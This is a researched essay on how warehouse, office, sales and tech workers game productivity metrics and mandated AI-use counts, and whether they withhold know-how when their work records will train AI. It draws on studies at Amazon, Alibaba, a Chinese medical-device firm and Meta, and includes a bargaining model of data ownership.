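If a pace-setting system used 4 seconds as the time per book, it would set a target of 900 books an hour, when even this stower can manage only 600. He can reach 600 only with identical items, because different items, such as a kettle, a lamp and a yoga mat, can't be shelved in one pile. A system trained to stow from his scans would also learn the steps in the wrong order. And if he miscounts, the stock record shows ten books on a shelf that holds nine.

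Amazon's French warehouses had a check that might catch a worker who did the same trick faster. It signalled an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one (European Data Protection Board, *Employee monitoring*). According to The Record, the reasoning was that scanning so fast could cause mistakes. The check would not flag our stower, whose book scans are 4 seconds apart. The French regulator ruled the check illegal and fined Amazon €32 million for excessive surveillance (Insurance Journal, 2024). Amazon disagreed with the decision.

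### Corrections and hidden hours

Many errors in the record occur without workers using tricks. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees described scanners that logged them out halfway through a job. When conveyors broke down, the software counted missed targets against people who had nothing to work on. One worker complained that he could lose a full hour for being a minute late.

To get the record changed, honest workers have to explain each gap to a manager, who can clear it, leave it or issue a warning. One worker found that the software had recorded an hour of her work as a break. Her managers believed her because they had a decent relationship, but she thought that others might have had trouble. If this is common, the corrected logs are more accurate for workers who get on with their managers. A model trained on those logs to predict poor performance would partly be predicting how well workers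 get on with their managers.

Faulty records also give honest workers a reason to use tricks. A stower who loses ten minutes to a broken conveyor, and doubts that her manager will deduct them, can make up the shortfall with a few fast scans. Her rate for the day might then reflect her effort better, even though the times used to calculate it are false.

Managers' own figures include throughput per hour, which is the number of items a team handles divided by its total hours. A worker said that managers could edit an employee's timeline, and that they often "hide hours" so that this figure doesn't make them look bad. If a team handles 10,000 items in 100 hours and the manager removes ten of those hours from the calculation, throughput rises from 100 items an hour to about 111. Staffing software that used the edited record would plan 90 hours for the next 10,000 items, ten fewer than the team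 needs.

Amazon's documents give this story some support. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider investigation, reports that Amazon admitted internally that some warehouses used too many staff and hid hours by editing time records. The company was testing software that recommends where warehouse staff should work, and managers kept overriding it. They worried that it would leave their areas with too few people, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. Software trained on records with hidden hours would recommend too few people, but no one has shown that hidden hours affected Amazon's software.

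One Amazon document argued that the company couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy unless it enforced the recommendations. That is a fair point, because nobody sees how a recommendation would have turned out when a manager overrides it. But enforcement would also prevent managers from using what they know about their staff. One manager asked whether the software understood that a 6-foot-3 man named Henry was far better at some work than a tiny 67-year-old named Henrietta. Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of its report was wrong, that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions.

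### Playing the game

To explain why workers put so much ingenuity into numbers they resent, Cheon and Erickson draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory and wrote about it in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The factory paid a bonus for output above a quota. Workers improvised tools and sped up their machines to beat the quota, which they called "making out." Burawoy became absorbed in this himself, although he knew it mostly benefited the company. He thought neither coercion nor the extra money could explain his devotion. In his view, such *work games* relieved boredom and gave workers a sense of control, and anyone who played also consented to the rules.

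Cheon and Erickson argue that Amazon workers' tricks similarly combine resistance with consent. A picker who prints barcodes ignores the computer's instructions about where to walk, but she accepts that her pick rate is what counts. Workers whose workstation has no chair quietly break a rule by resting on a case of bottled water, but they keep up their rate. Cheon and Erickson contrast both with people who refuse to take part, such as those who hide in the toilets or fake their GPS location to clock in from somewhere else. They expect Amazon to leave most of the tricks alone because they serve its goal of high productivity.

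That prediction depends on whether the higher productivity is real. Amazon benefits when a stower shelves ten books in one movement, but not when a picker passes a long route to a colleague. It could lose a lot if its software set targets from the resulting scores.

The comparison with Burawoy's factory is also imperfect, because Amazon can dismiss workers for missing a quota and gives them nothing for beating it. The picker who printed barcodes said she used tricks because she was "concerned about my rate", which sounds more like fear than enjoyment. The stower with the books fits Burawoy's theory better. Amazon could use its logs to check which motive is more common. If workers use tricks mainly out of fear, recorded rates should bunch just above the target, whereas workers who enjoy the game would presumably keep going past it.

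### Packers who ignore the algorithm

Like the delivery workers in New York who ignored recommendations, warehouse packers sometimes have information that the software lacks. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, where an algorithm tells packers which box to use for an order, which items to put in it and in what sequence. The algorithm prioritizes filling the box tightly. Packers deviated from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, and about three-quarters of the changes were to a larger box, according to a summary by the researcher Imdahl.

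Sun and colleagues identify two reasons packers depart from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes the packer has information that the algorithm doesn't and finds a better solution. A packer might see, for example, that a vase needs more padding than its measurements suggest. In other cases the instructions are complicated, and the packer can't follow them exactly or would rather not. Departures increased packing time overall, so packers didn't always improve on the algorithm.

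The researchers then built a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Because the orders were randomly assigned, this is much stronger evidence of what packers do than interviews are.

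Alibaba got this improvement by learning from packers' departures. The new algorithm only had to predict when packers would switch boxes, which didn't require information about their reasons. A packing robot that learned by copying the same workers would need that information, because it should use a larger box for the vase, but there is no reason for it to copy a person's dislike of fiddly instructions.

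## How do sales and office staff respond when software counts their work?

A large medical-device company in China gave its office staff an AI assistant, found that few of them used it, and started counting their queries. Many employees then made exactly the number of queries the company asked for, partly by repeating questions. Unlike a warehouse scan, which usually means that somebody handled an object, a query shows only that somebody typed something, not whether they read the answer.

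### Two hundred queries a month

The company, which researchers call MedTech, gave its non-production staff access to the assistant on 1 March 2025. The assistant searched technical documents, customer records and regulatory files, and a salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. By the end of March only 14.8% of staff had tried it. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of them, about 5,000 people, to make at least 200 queries a month. According to Gong, Li and Pu (2026) in *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption*, employees got a formal warning the first time they fell below 180 queries and a fine of RMB 200, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they kept falling short.

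*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a fuller study of the same company, draws on the text and time of every query. By the end of June, 59.1% of staff had used the assistant at least once. The order applied to everybody at the same time, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have started anyway. But use jumped so sharply in April that the order probably caused most of the increase.

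Staff used the assistant about as much as they had to. Among the monthly totals of people who used it at all, 12% were exactly 200 queries and 95% were no higher than 220. Each workday early in the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7% to 8% for each of the last few workdays. An engineer who saw only the dates might conclude that staff needed help with month-end reports.

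Gong and colleagues counted a query as low-quality if it was personal, off-task, or an exact repeat of one the same employee had made that month. They used a language model to classify whether queries were about work, and its labels agreed well with those of human readers on a sample of 1,000. By this definition, 31% of queries were low-quality.

Some of those repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, but the definition probably misses more gaming than it wrongly includes. An old question with one word changed doesn't count as a repeat, and the model classified even a single term from the employee's field as work-related. An employee could type the names of 200 heart valves and catheters, ignore every answer, and have none of it counted as gaming.

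### Halving the target

In July, after branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters cut the target to 100 without looking at the queries themselves. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as a new rule, and others treated it as a guideline that needed confirming. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight switched later, and 15 still required 200 queries in December. The staggered timing let the researchers compare employees under the two targets in the same month.

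| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' monthly totals exactly on target | 12% | 11% |
| Users' monthly totals more than 10% above target | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

The bunching moved almost unchanged to the new target of 100, so people were still aiming for the target. But more of them now kept going after reaching it. Gong and colleagues compared branches before and after they switched, and estimate that the lower target cut queries by about 29 per employee per month, or 30%. About 26 of the 29 were repeated or off-task. The estimated fall in other queries was under three, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the data are also compatible with a fall of 14.

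That small average combines two opposite changes. Employees who had previously been close to 200 made about 20 fewer apparently work-related queries a month and 39 fewer repeated or off-task ones. Everyone else made about 14 more apparently work-related queries and 13 fewer of the others. Many of the first group's 20 lost queries seem likely to have been filler that happened to mention work, though the group may have lost some useful habits.

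The study also has individual sales figures for more than 500 salespeople in eight branches. Their monthly sales rose by about 7% after the target fell. This estimate comes from the staggered switch, so it is evidence that the lower target caused the rise. With so few branches, though, the true effect could plausibly be between 1% and 15%.

In the earlier case study, Gong and colleagues reported that more queries overall went with lower sales, while more work-relevant queries went with higher sales. In the fuller analysis, the link with the total is too weak to distinguish from chance, but the links with particular kinds of query remain. An extra 100 low-quality queries go with about 2.5% lower sales, and an extra 100 work-related ones with about 1.8% higher sales. These correlations don't establish that low-quality queries reduce sales. A salesperson whose customers are away, for example,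 may sell little that month and have plenty of time to fill a quota.

Less wasted time can't easily explain the whole 7% rise in sales either. Sales staff made about 28 fewer low-quality queries a month. Based on the correlation, that would mean 0.7% more sales, a tenth of the estimated rise. If each query took two minutes, they saved less than an hour a month. Maybe the month-end rush fell when salespeople were trying to close deals, or maybe the true effect is at the low end of the range.

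### Giving the AI the bad customers

The MedTech log overstated the assistant's popularity, but staff at a Chinese online school made a tool look worse than it was, apparently without trying to influence any score. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, by Cao, Hu and colleagues, is about salespeople who arranged trial lessons for children. For each prospective customer, they could choose a teacher themselves or press a button to let an algorithm choose. They used the algorithm for about 20% of these customers, mostly those who were unlikely to buy.

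Suppose a salesperson has 100 leads, half good and half weak. Good leads buy 30% of the time and weak ones 10%, whether she or the algorithm chooses the teacher. She gives the algorithm 20 leads, of which 16 are weak. These numbers are invented, because the company didn't let the researchers publish its sales rates.

| Who chose the teacher | Good leads | Weak leads | Expected sales | Share who buy |
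|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4 | 16 | 2.8 | 14% |
| Salesperson | 46 | 34 | 17.2 | 21.5% |

The algorithm is exactly as good as she is, but its record looks a third worse. Even if it raised every lead's chance of buying by a fifth, its rate would be 16.8%, still below hers. It would have to be more than 50% better than her to match her recorded rate.

An analyst could correct for this by comparing only leads with the same label, since the company labeled leads as high-quality or not. But a salesperson who has just spoken to a parent on the phone knows more about the lead than the label shows. If she keeps the keenest of the "high-quality" leads for herself, part of the bias remains.

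The company avoided the problem by running an experiment in May and June 2019. For three weeks, 59 salespeople had to use the algorithm for every lead, 53 couldn't use it at all, and 59 could choose. The share of leads who bought was about 0.3 percentage points higher in the first group than in the group with a choice, a difference well within the range of chance. So the algorithm did about as well as people, and CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* adds that it saved them effort. In the month after the experiment, salespeople who had been forced to use the algorithm increased their voluntary use of it by 15.8 percentage points relative to the group with a choice. They also gave it more of their good leads.

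Jiankun Sun, one of the researchers, describes a vicious cycle in Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*. Staff distrust the tool and give it unimportant work, its results look poor, and they distrust it more. There is good evidence that staff distrust the tool and give it unimportant work, but weaker evidence that poor results deepen their distrust. Cao and colleagues found that before the experiment, salespeople's use of the algorithm didn't vary with how well it had recently performed for them. They seem to have avoided it from the start and paid little attention to its results.

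Some salespeople may also have credited the algorithm with a good month that was partly luck. Those whose sales rate improved most while using it during the experiment tended to use it more afterwards. But the average rate rose by about 1.6 percentage points both in their group and in the group with a choice, so the algorithm probably didn't cause the rise.

Requiring salespeople to use the algorithm gave the school a fair test of it, because they applied it to bookings they were making anyway and had no quota to fill. MedTech's order filled a log with junk because staff could meet their target without doing any work.

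### Claiming sales that nobody made

At both companies, staff produced the misleading record themselves. At one, a large European telecoms company, managers coached them in doing so. João Vieira da Cunha spent 15 months there in a unit that the researchers call DeskSales, where inexperienced staff sold to corporate customers by phone. *Information Technology and the First-Line Manager's Dilemma* (da Cunha and Carugati, 2009) draws on 51 team calls he observed and 55 interviews. The company had just installed Siebel, a program in which salespeople log customer contacts and deals, and was using the entries to calculate bonuses.

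The unit's head, Mariah, had promised $350 million of sales in eight months, a rate about 59% higher than the $330 million in twelve months that the company had asked for. She also required everyone to log seven customer calls a day. *Systems of Transfiguration and the Adoption of IT Under Surveillance* (da Cunha and Carugati, 2013) reports that the unit was about 15% behind target after the first quarter, and that managers began teaching staff to report as sales the orders that customers had placed on their own initiative.

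Da Cunha told Business Digest that the orders behind these figures were real, but the claim that a salesperson had won them was false. One manager, Nina, explained how to search the company's revenue system for unclaimed income, which she called a way "to get revenue without having to sell anything". She held up the example of a colleague who got involved in an $8.6 million deal to put broadband CDs in a retailer's shops. His contribution was to phone the shops and check that the CDs had arrived.

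Staff also kept real sales out of the system. Once they had met their target for the quarter, they saved further deals for the next one. When a team fell behind, its manager went round asking whether anybody had sales "squirreled away under the blankets". This withholding makes a salesperson's results look much steadier than they are. Salespeople elsewhere do it too. Gardner, Wong and Butler (2025) interviewed people in several industries for *How Salespeople Game the System*. They call the practice sandbagging and list it alongside falsified data and fake customers.

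The oddest entries in Siebel were salespeople's estimates of how likely each open deal was to close. A deal that first appeared at 100% would reveal that the customer had already ordered, so managers told staff to log it at a lower figure and close it a few days later. One manager told his team to enter 40% for deals they were completely sure of. A forecasting model trained on these records would learn that DeskSales closes nearly all the deals it records as doubtful. If the company then gave the unit some deals that really were doubtful, the forecast would be far too high.

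Mariah believed that a shared system made the unit's performance "totally transparent". She had little reason to doubt the figures, since she used them to impress her own superiors. Her targets still counted people who were away on training, so managers stopped new recruits from attending most of their courses, and the recruits became even less able to sell.

Da Cunha told Business Digest that staff didn't seem to do this for extra money, and that they complained it was unethical and took time. But money must have played some part, because managers got their bonus only if everyone on the team met the target. The study describes in unusual detail how a whole hierarchy can produce bad data together, but it covers only one unit, more than twenty years ago, so it isn't evidence of how common this is.

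### Watching strong and weak sellers

Monitoring can also change the selling itself. A Chinese company that supplies shops with infant products began tracking its salespeople by phone GPS. Ioannis Bellos, Brad Greenwood and their colleagues compared sales before and after the tracking reached different salespeople. In *Is IT That You Can't Learn, Or You Won't Learn?* they report that tracking raised sales on average, but that the gain came from people who had been selling little, while the best salespeople got worse.

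Some of this might look like luck wearing off, since salespeople usually improve after a terrible few months and slip after a wonderful few. But that also happens to untracked salespeople, so a comparison with them should remove most of it.

Further analysis suggests that weak sellers mainly worked harder and didn't become more skilled. Strong sellers abandoned routines that had worked, and divided their time badly between tasks and between shops. Perhaps a good seller who used to spend a whole afternoon with one promising shopkeeper started visiting five shops to look busy on the GPS map. The company benefits from the average gain. But if it later used the GPS records to teach new recruits or an AI how its best people work, it would be copying how they work under observation, which is worse than the way they worked when they became the best.

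### Feedback from a machine

The salespeople with GPS on their phones knew that somebody was watching. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it matters if workers think the watcher is a person or a machine. The study followed 265 new call centre employees at a financial company in Asia who phoned people with overdue loans. Each employee made 100 calls a day, and each day either an AI system or an experienced manager reviewed five of the calls and emailed the employee a list of mistakes with suggested corrections.

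The company randomly chose who wrote the feedback and, separately, who employees would think had written it, so it deceived about half of them. The table gives the average amount each employee collected per day over the month, in local currency.

| Who wrote the feedback | Employees told it was AI | Employees told it was a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

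Employees collected 12.9% more overall when the feedback came from AI rather than managers, regardless of which they believed had written it. The AI's emails listed about 24 mistakes, compared with 11 in the managers'. Employees collected 5.4% less overall when they believed the feedback came from AI, whether or not it did. In a survey afterwards, those employees trusted the feedback less and worried more that AI would replace them.

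AI feedback still helped when employees knew about it, although the finding is sometimes summarised as if the benefit disappeared. Among employees who were told the source of their feedback, those who got it from AI collected 6.9% more than those who got it from a manager. Believing that the feedback came from AI roughly halved the benefit. A company that tried the system secretly would see a gain of 13.3%, which would shrink once it told everyone.

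The drop was clearest among employees who had been there for three months or less. Nobody in the experiment had been there for more than seven months, so it provides little evidence about experienced staff. But it is strong evidence that people's beliefs about a system can change their work even when the system does the same thing. The company's AI was trained on recordings of calls like these. If it were trained on new recordings, the data would include slightly worse calls from people who knew the AI was monitoring them.

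Being watched can also discourage people from using AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 freelancers sorted images with the help of AI recommendations, hoping to win better-paid work. Some knew that the person evaluating them could see how much they had relied on the AI. The paper treats their concern about how this would look as a barrier to using AI. A count of AI use might therefore be too low among these freelancers, who had reason to appear independent, and too high at MedTech, where employees had reason to appear keen.

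### Token leaderboards

In 2026 some engineers at Meta and Amazon could compete over how much AI they used, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count and bill for. Tech Wire Asia (2026) summarises reporting by The Information on Claudeonomics, a dashboard that a Meta employee built and named after Anthropic's Claude. It ranked the top 250 users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as Token Legend. The dashboard disappeared two days after it appeared in the news in April, the same month Meta told staff that it would record their computers. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked by the company.

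Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. The Financial Times reported that some staff were giving AI agents unnecessary work to climb the company's leaderboard, KiroRank, a practice engineers called *tokenmaxxing*. *Amazon Employees Forced to Hit Quotas on AI Use*, by Wilkins, quotes one employee who told the newspaper, "Some people are just using MeshClaw to maximise their token usage," referring to Amazon's in-house agent. On an anonymous forum, another employee boasted of setting ten agents to analyse an annoying project manager's messages.

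Amazon replied to the Financial Times that thousands of its employees used the agent every day to automate repetitive tasks. It shut KiroRank on 29 May, a decision the Financial Times attributed to computing costs. A spokesperson told Business Insider that a group of employees had created the tracker informally and had never meant it to promote AI use for its own sake. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, warned employees against using AI without a good reason.

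The reports establish that tokenmaxxing happened at Amazon, but not how much. They rely on a few anonymous employees, and forum posts may be jokes. The evidence for Meta is even weaker, since a high rank on Claudeonomics could equally be the result of a demanding project. MedTech's 31% is a much better measurement, but it would be a mistake to apply it to Amazon. A MedTech employee had to type every query, so filling the quota took her time, whereas an engineer can leave ten agents running unattended at the company's expense.

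Both companies kept measuring AI use but changed their measures. Amazon now tracks how much AI-assisted code actually goes into use, a figure that idle agents can't raise by themselves. An engineer might still raise it by releasing one change in several pieces, unless the company's adjustments account for this. In June Meta moved to cap its internal spending on AI and set up alerts for unusual spikes, and staff began to talk about *tokenminimizing*. Meta's token records for 2026 could therefore make it look as if engineers lost interest in AI over the summer, even if they found it as useful as ever.

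## Do workers hold back when the record will train an AI?

MedTech's staff repeated questions because somebody was counting their queries. A worker whose records will train an AI worries instead that it will learn to do her job. A better score doesn't help her much with that, but keeping what she knows out of the record might. In *Labor as Capital*, the economists Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li tested whether people react this way. The paper has at least two versions, which report different experiments. People mostly said what they would do in the first version, while in the second they could turn down money.

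### Two videos

The September 2025 draft by Cullen and colleagues describes an experiment with 1,039 employed Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Each watched one of two animated videos, about two minutes long, on what AI can do at work. Both videos mention customer service, expense reports and consultants' slides. The control video shows AI performing these tasks, while the treatment video shows it learning them from recordings of workers' calls, mouse movements and presentations.

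The treatment video does more than describe this link to workers' data, which the draft presents as the only difference. It tells viewers that their employer owns the data, that an AI can keep using their expertise after they leave, and that whoever owns the AI can share their skills with anyone. The video is partly a warning, and a plain sentence in a staff handbook would probably have less effect.

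The video did get its main point across. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants three questions about what AI learns from, such as whether a warehouse robot would gain most from manuals, location data or videos of experienced workers. People who had seen the treatment video got about 1.6 right on average, compared with 1.0 in the control group.

Participants also had plenty they could hold back. More than 80% said they knew things about dealing with clients or managing projects that their employer had never written down. About 60% had useful work information in personal emails or chats.

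### What workers said they would do

The researchers asked how willing people were to share their skills with their employer in five ways, and how they would react to being monitored.

| Response | Control video | AI-training video |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to give a recorded demonstration | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Unwilling to document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Unwilling to accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
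| Unwilling to share unofficial messages | 18.2% | 23.9% |
| Unwilling to share personal AI prompts | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Would work more slowly if monitored | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Would do worse work if monitored | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Would use monitored systems less | 18.2% | 22.9% |

Cullen and colleagues combine the first five rows into an index of withholding. The treatment video raised this index by 35%, with average unwillingness rising from about 13% to 17%. Most people in both groups were not unwilling to share. The rise in the index is statistically significant, but among the separate items, only the one for documentation is significant at the usual 5% level.

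The last three rows form a second index, which rose by 19%. That increase could easily be due to chance, and most of it came from people who said they would avoid monitored systems. The share who said they would do worse work hardly changed.

These are stated intentions, which may overstate or understate how much workers would hold back. A participant who has just watched a video about AI copying her skills can guess which answer the researchers expect. Others might not admit, even in an anonymous survey, that they would slow down.

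### Turning down ten dollars

Survey-taking is a job that AI could do, since companies now build models that imitate how people answer market research. The researchers in the 2025 experiment could therefore ask about real data, and they requested participants' permission to use that day's answers to develop such a model. About 95% of the control group agreed. The treatment video lowered this share by 3 percentage points, a borderline statistically significant difference.

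The researchers also asked what people would charge for a 100-minute survey made specifically to train a model. The control group wanted $49 on average and the treatment group wanted $63. When the researchers added that they might use someone else's data if the price was too high, the averages fell to $37 and $42. Neither gap between the groups is statistically significant. The reminder about competition seems to have mattered about as much as the video.

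The March 2026 version has a tougher test. It had 971 participants, and the treatment video now explained that AI could learn from their own survey responses too, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. When offered a $10 bonus for their past survey data, 41% of the treatment group refused to sell, compared with 25% of the control group. The treatment group was also less willing to take future surveys at their existing pay.

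With roughly 485 people in each group, a simple calculation gives a range of 10 to 22 percentage points for the true difference. At the prices the control group asked for in the earlier experiment, $10 would pay for about 20 minutes of work, and these participants had already done the work and only had to say yes. Few people would give that up just to please a researcher, so this result is much better evidence than the 35% rise in stated withholding.

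Surprisingly, the refusal rate in the control group was much higher than in 2025, when only 5% refused a request that came with no bonus. The offer of money may have made people wonder what their data were worth, or the new request may have described more plainly how the data would be used. The change between the two control groups was larger than the effect of either video, so a company can't rely on any one of these percentages to predict how many of its staff will object.

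Refusing is easier in an online survey than in a main job, because nobody gets fired for withholding their survey answers. But people also have less reason to refuse, because they would lose less if an AI took over their surveys than if it took over their career.

### Does it matter who gets the knowledge?

Some people may dislike handing over their expertise to anyone. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, compared sharing expertise with AI to sharing it with people. They recruited 61 professionals in sales, marketing, human resources and management, and gave each a realistic problem. A human resources worker, for example, had to handle an employee's private complaint about a manager, which the employee didn't want filed. Participants decided what to do, explained why and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. Software then turned their answers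 into reusable advice.

Participants then chose whether to let others in an organisation reuse the advice. 30 of 31 agreed when the others were human professionals, and 23 of 30 agreed when they were AI systems. The difference is unlikely to be pure chance, but only eight people refused in total, so its size is very uncertain. Participants made broadly similar choices about adding their advice to a real repository. Those in the AI group worried more about being replaced and about losing control of how their knowledge would be interpreted.

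Three-quarters still agreed to share with AI, and they had no boss to displease by refusing. The experiment can't show whether people would explain themselves less fully if they knew about the AI from the start, because most participants didn't know while working that the study was about sharing with AI. The $10 offer has the same limitation because it applied to answers people had already given.

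### How hiding can hurt both sides

Cullen and colleagues also built a model of why a worker might hold back and what would be lost if she did. In each of two periods, the firm and the worker negotiate a wage, and then she decides how much of her knowledge to put into the job. Records from the first period train an AI. In the second period, the firm can use the AI if they fail to agree, so it needs her less.

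Suppose she can produce 100 in each period, and the two sides split equally whatever they gain by working together. The AI can produce 60% of whatever she reveals. If she reveals $k$ in the first period, her wage in the second is

$$w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100 - 0.6k)$$

Without AI, the worker and the firm each get 50 per period. If the worker reveals everything because she doesn't know about the AI, the firm can later produce 60 without her. Hiring her in the second period then adds only 40, so her wage falls to 20 and the firm keeps 80.

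Suppose she finds out, and can hide half of what she knows without any effort. The AI can then produce only 30, and her second-period wage rises to 35. But in this model, hiding half her knowledge also halves her output, so she produces 50 in the first period instead of 100.

| | Worker's total | Firm's total | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| She reveals everything, unaware of the AI | 70 | 130 | 200 |
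| She hides half and the firm doesn't expect it | 85 | 65 | 150 |
| She hides half and the firm expects it | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The outcome in the third row can't last, because a firm that expects her to hide half will offer a first wage of 25 instead of 50. Both sides then end up worse off than they were without AI, and she even earns less than she did when she was unaware of the AI. She would promise to reveal everything in return for 50, but the firm has no reason to believe her, because once she has that wage she gains 15 by hiding. The firm would also gain, from 90 to 100, if it could convince her that it would never train an AI on her work.

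The table assumes that the two sides split each period's output separately. In the full model they think ahead, and the worker can demand some compensation in her first wage for the bargaining power she is about to lose. By the model's equations, that wage would be 40 instead of 25, and each side would end up with 75, which is still a loss for both.

A bigger problem is the assumption that hiding knowledge makes today's work worse. Some hiding does, but an agent can also fix a customer's printer by phone and leave the details out of her notes. If she produced 100 and kept half of it off the record, she would earn 85 and the firm 115. The firm would gain less from its AI than it had hoped, but it would still do better than with no AI. The survey answers look more like this milder case, since people who saw the treatment video mostly objected to documentation and monitoring and showed little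 interest in doing worse work.

The AI in the example is also never better than the worker, so it adds nothing to output and only moves money to the firm. A real company might want the AI mainly to help weaker staff, and could then profit even from a partial record.

### When colleagues have already told the AI

With more than one worker, each person's choice depends on what the others do. Suppose two equally good workers do the same job, the AI learns from whichever record is better, and hiding is extra trouble that each of them counts as a loss of 5. If one reveals everything, the AI can produce 60 regardless of what the other does, so the other has no reason to hide. If one hides half, the other gains 15 by hiding too, which outweighs the loss of 5.

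This resembles the airport drivers' problem. Withholding works only if nearly everyone does it, and a single colleague who shares what they know can make it pointless. This suggests that withholding is common in small teams of specialists and rare in a call centre with a thousand agents, although neither version of the experiment tested this.

An experiment now under way might show whether workers hold back when the record will train an AI. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) is a registered study of a large consulting firm that invited about 5,000 employees to build AI agents trained on their own knowledge. Half the teams can earn credit, including recognition, promotion opportunities and intellectual property they can take with them if they leave. The other teams hear nothing about credit. The survey also asks employees whether their decision would depend on how many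 similar colleagues sign up, which is the subject of the model.

The registration has no results yet. The researchers expect only 10% to 20% of employees to respond, and those who do may be unusually keen on AI. Still, the study examines a choice people make at their main job, about knowledge their employer really wants.

### Who should own the record?

In the United States, employers generally own what their staff produce at work and decide what happens to data about how they work. Half of the control group in the 2025 experiment agreed with this arrangement, and 14% disagreed. The treatment video raised the share who strongly disagreed from 6% to 11%.

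Cullen and colleagues then asked the treatment group about three alternatives. Individual ownership, under which each worker could refuse to let an employer train AI on her data or name a price, had the most support, at about 70% in the draft's text but 64% in its chart. Collective ownership, under which workers in the same role decide together, and a ban on using work data for AI each got 46%. Most people wouldn't take a pay cut for any of the three.

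Individual ownership would remove the reason to hide, since a worker who reveals more has more to sell. But it can leave her no better off. Suppose three workers have identical knowledge, and the AI needs only one good record. If one of them threatens to withdraw her data, the firm loses nothing, because the other two records still let its AI produce 60 in her place. Her second wage is therefore 20, the same as if she had no rights over the data. All three are in this position, so each earns 70 over the two periods instead of 100. Even if workers had all the bargaining power, their second wage would be 40, compared with 100 without AI.

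If the three workers bargain as a group, the firm loses all three records when talks fail and has no AI to use instead. Each worker therefore gets 50 and has no reason to hide anything. If the AI also raised output in another job from 30 to 60, the group would get half of that gain.

The argument depends heavily on workers being interchangeable. If only one person knows why a certain machine keeps failing, the firm can't learn that from her colleagues, so individual ownership serves her well. In the one-worker example, it would restore her full 100. The model also assumes that a worker who leaves earns nothing elsewhere. An experienced salesperson with offers from three competitors is in a much stronger position, at least until the competitors have similar AI.

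Collective ownership has its own difficulties. The firm in the model can't get data from anywhere else, but a real firm could hire contractors to demonstrate the same tasks or buy a system trained at another company. The model also leaves out conflict among the workers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that highly skilled workers might resent sharing the proceeds equally, and that the legal basis for ownership is unclear because workers create the data with the firm's equipment and information.

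*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) discusses this last problem. It describes the resulting AI as a joint product of the worker and the firm, because her judgment is mixed with company data, obligations to clients and work that the employer paid for. For example, a salesperson's notes on a difficult negotiation contain her sense of when to stop pushing, but also the customer's budget and her company's lowest price. She could hardly sell her judgment without selling that information too.

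Ajunwa takes the workers' side more firmly in a 2025 essay for the Yale Law Journal Forum, which calls such data "captured capital" and treats its collection as coercive. But workers may not need to own their data to control some uses of it. Cullen and colleagues point out that in 2023 the American actors' union won a contract that bars studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent.

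### Meta's keystroke recording

Meta set out to train AI agents on recordings of its employees' computer use, and initially gave employees no way to opt out. According to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report from April, the software for this programme, the Model Capability Initiative, covered US employees and ran on particular work apps and websites. Meta argued that agents meant to help people with everyday tasks on computers "need real examples of how people actually use them."

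Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the announcement coincided with a new round of layoffs, which left staff on edge. In mid-May, according to TNW (2026), employees at several US offices found leaflets calling the tracking software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" in meeting rooms, in toilets and on vending machines. The leaflets asked people to sign the petition and cited the US law that protects workers' right to organise.

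At the start of June, Meta made some concessions, letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to an internal memo reported by the BBC and cited in Toohey (2026), *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. By then, the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that Meta would grant every request. Opponents weren't satisfied, and Business Standard reported that they demanded Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever."

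Meta suspended the programme because of a security failure that exposed the recordings to other staff, which Washenko (2026) reported on 22 June in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. The programme was still suspended two months later. Meta has indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed.

The petition had won only pauses and possible exemptions before the leak, so we can't assume that it stopped the programme. We also can't tell how much of the anger was about AI training, because employees were worried about their privacy too, and might have been even if Meta had no plans for AI.

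The bargaining model partly fits the Meta case. Thousands of people at Meta can show a model how to use a dropdown menu, so one employee who opts out protects her privacy but hardly affects what the model learns, and therefore doesn't protect her job. A large group that refuses together has more influence, though Meta could presumably hire outsiders to do the same tasks.

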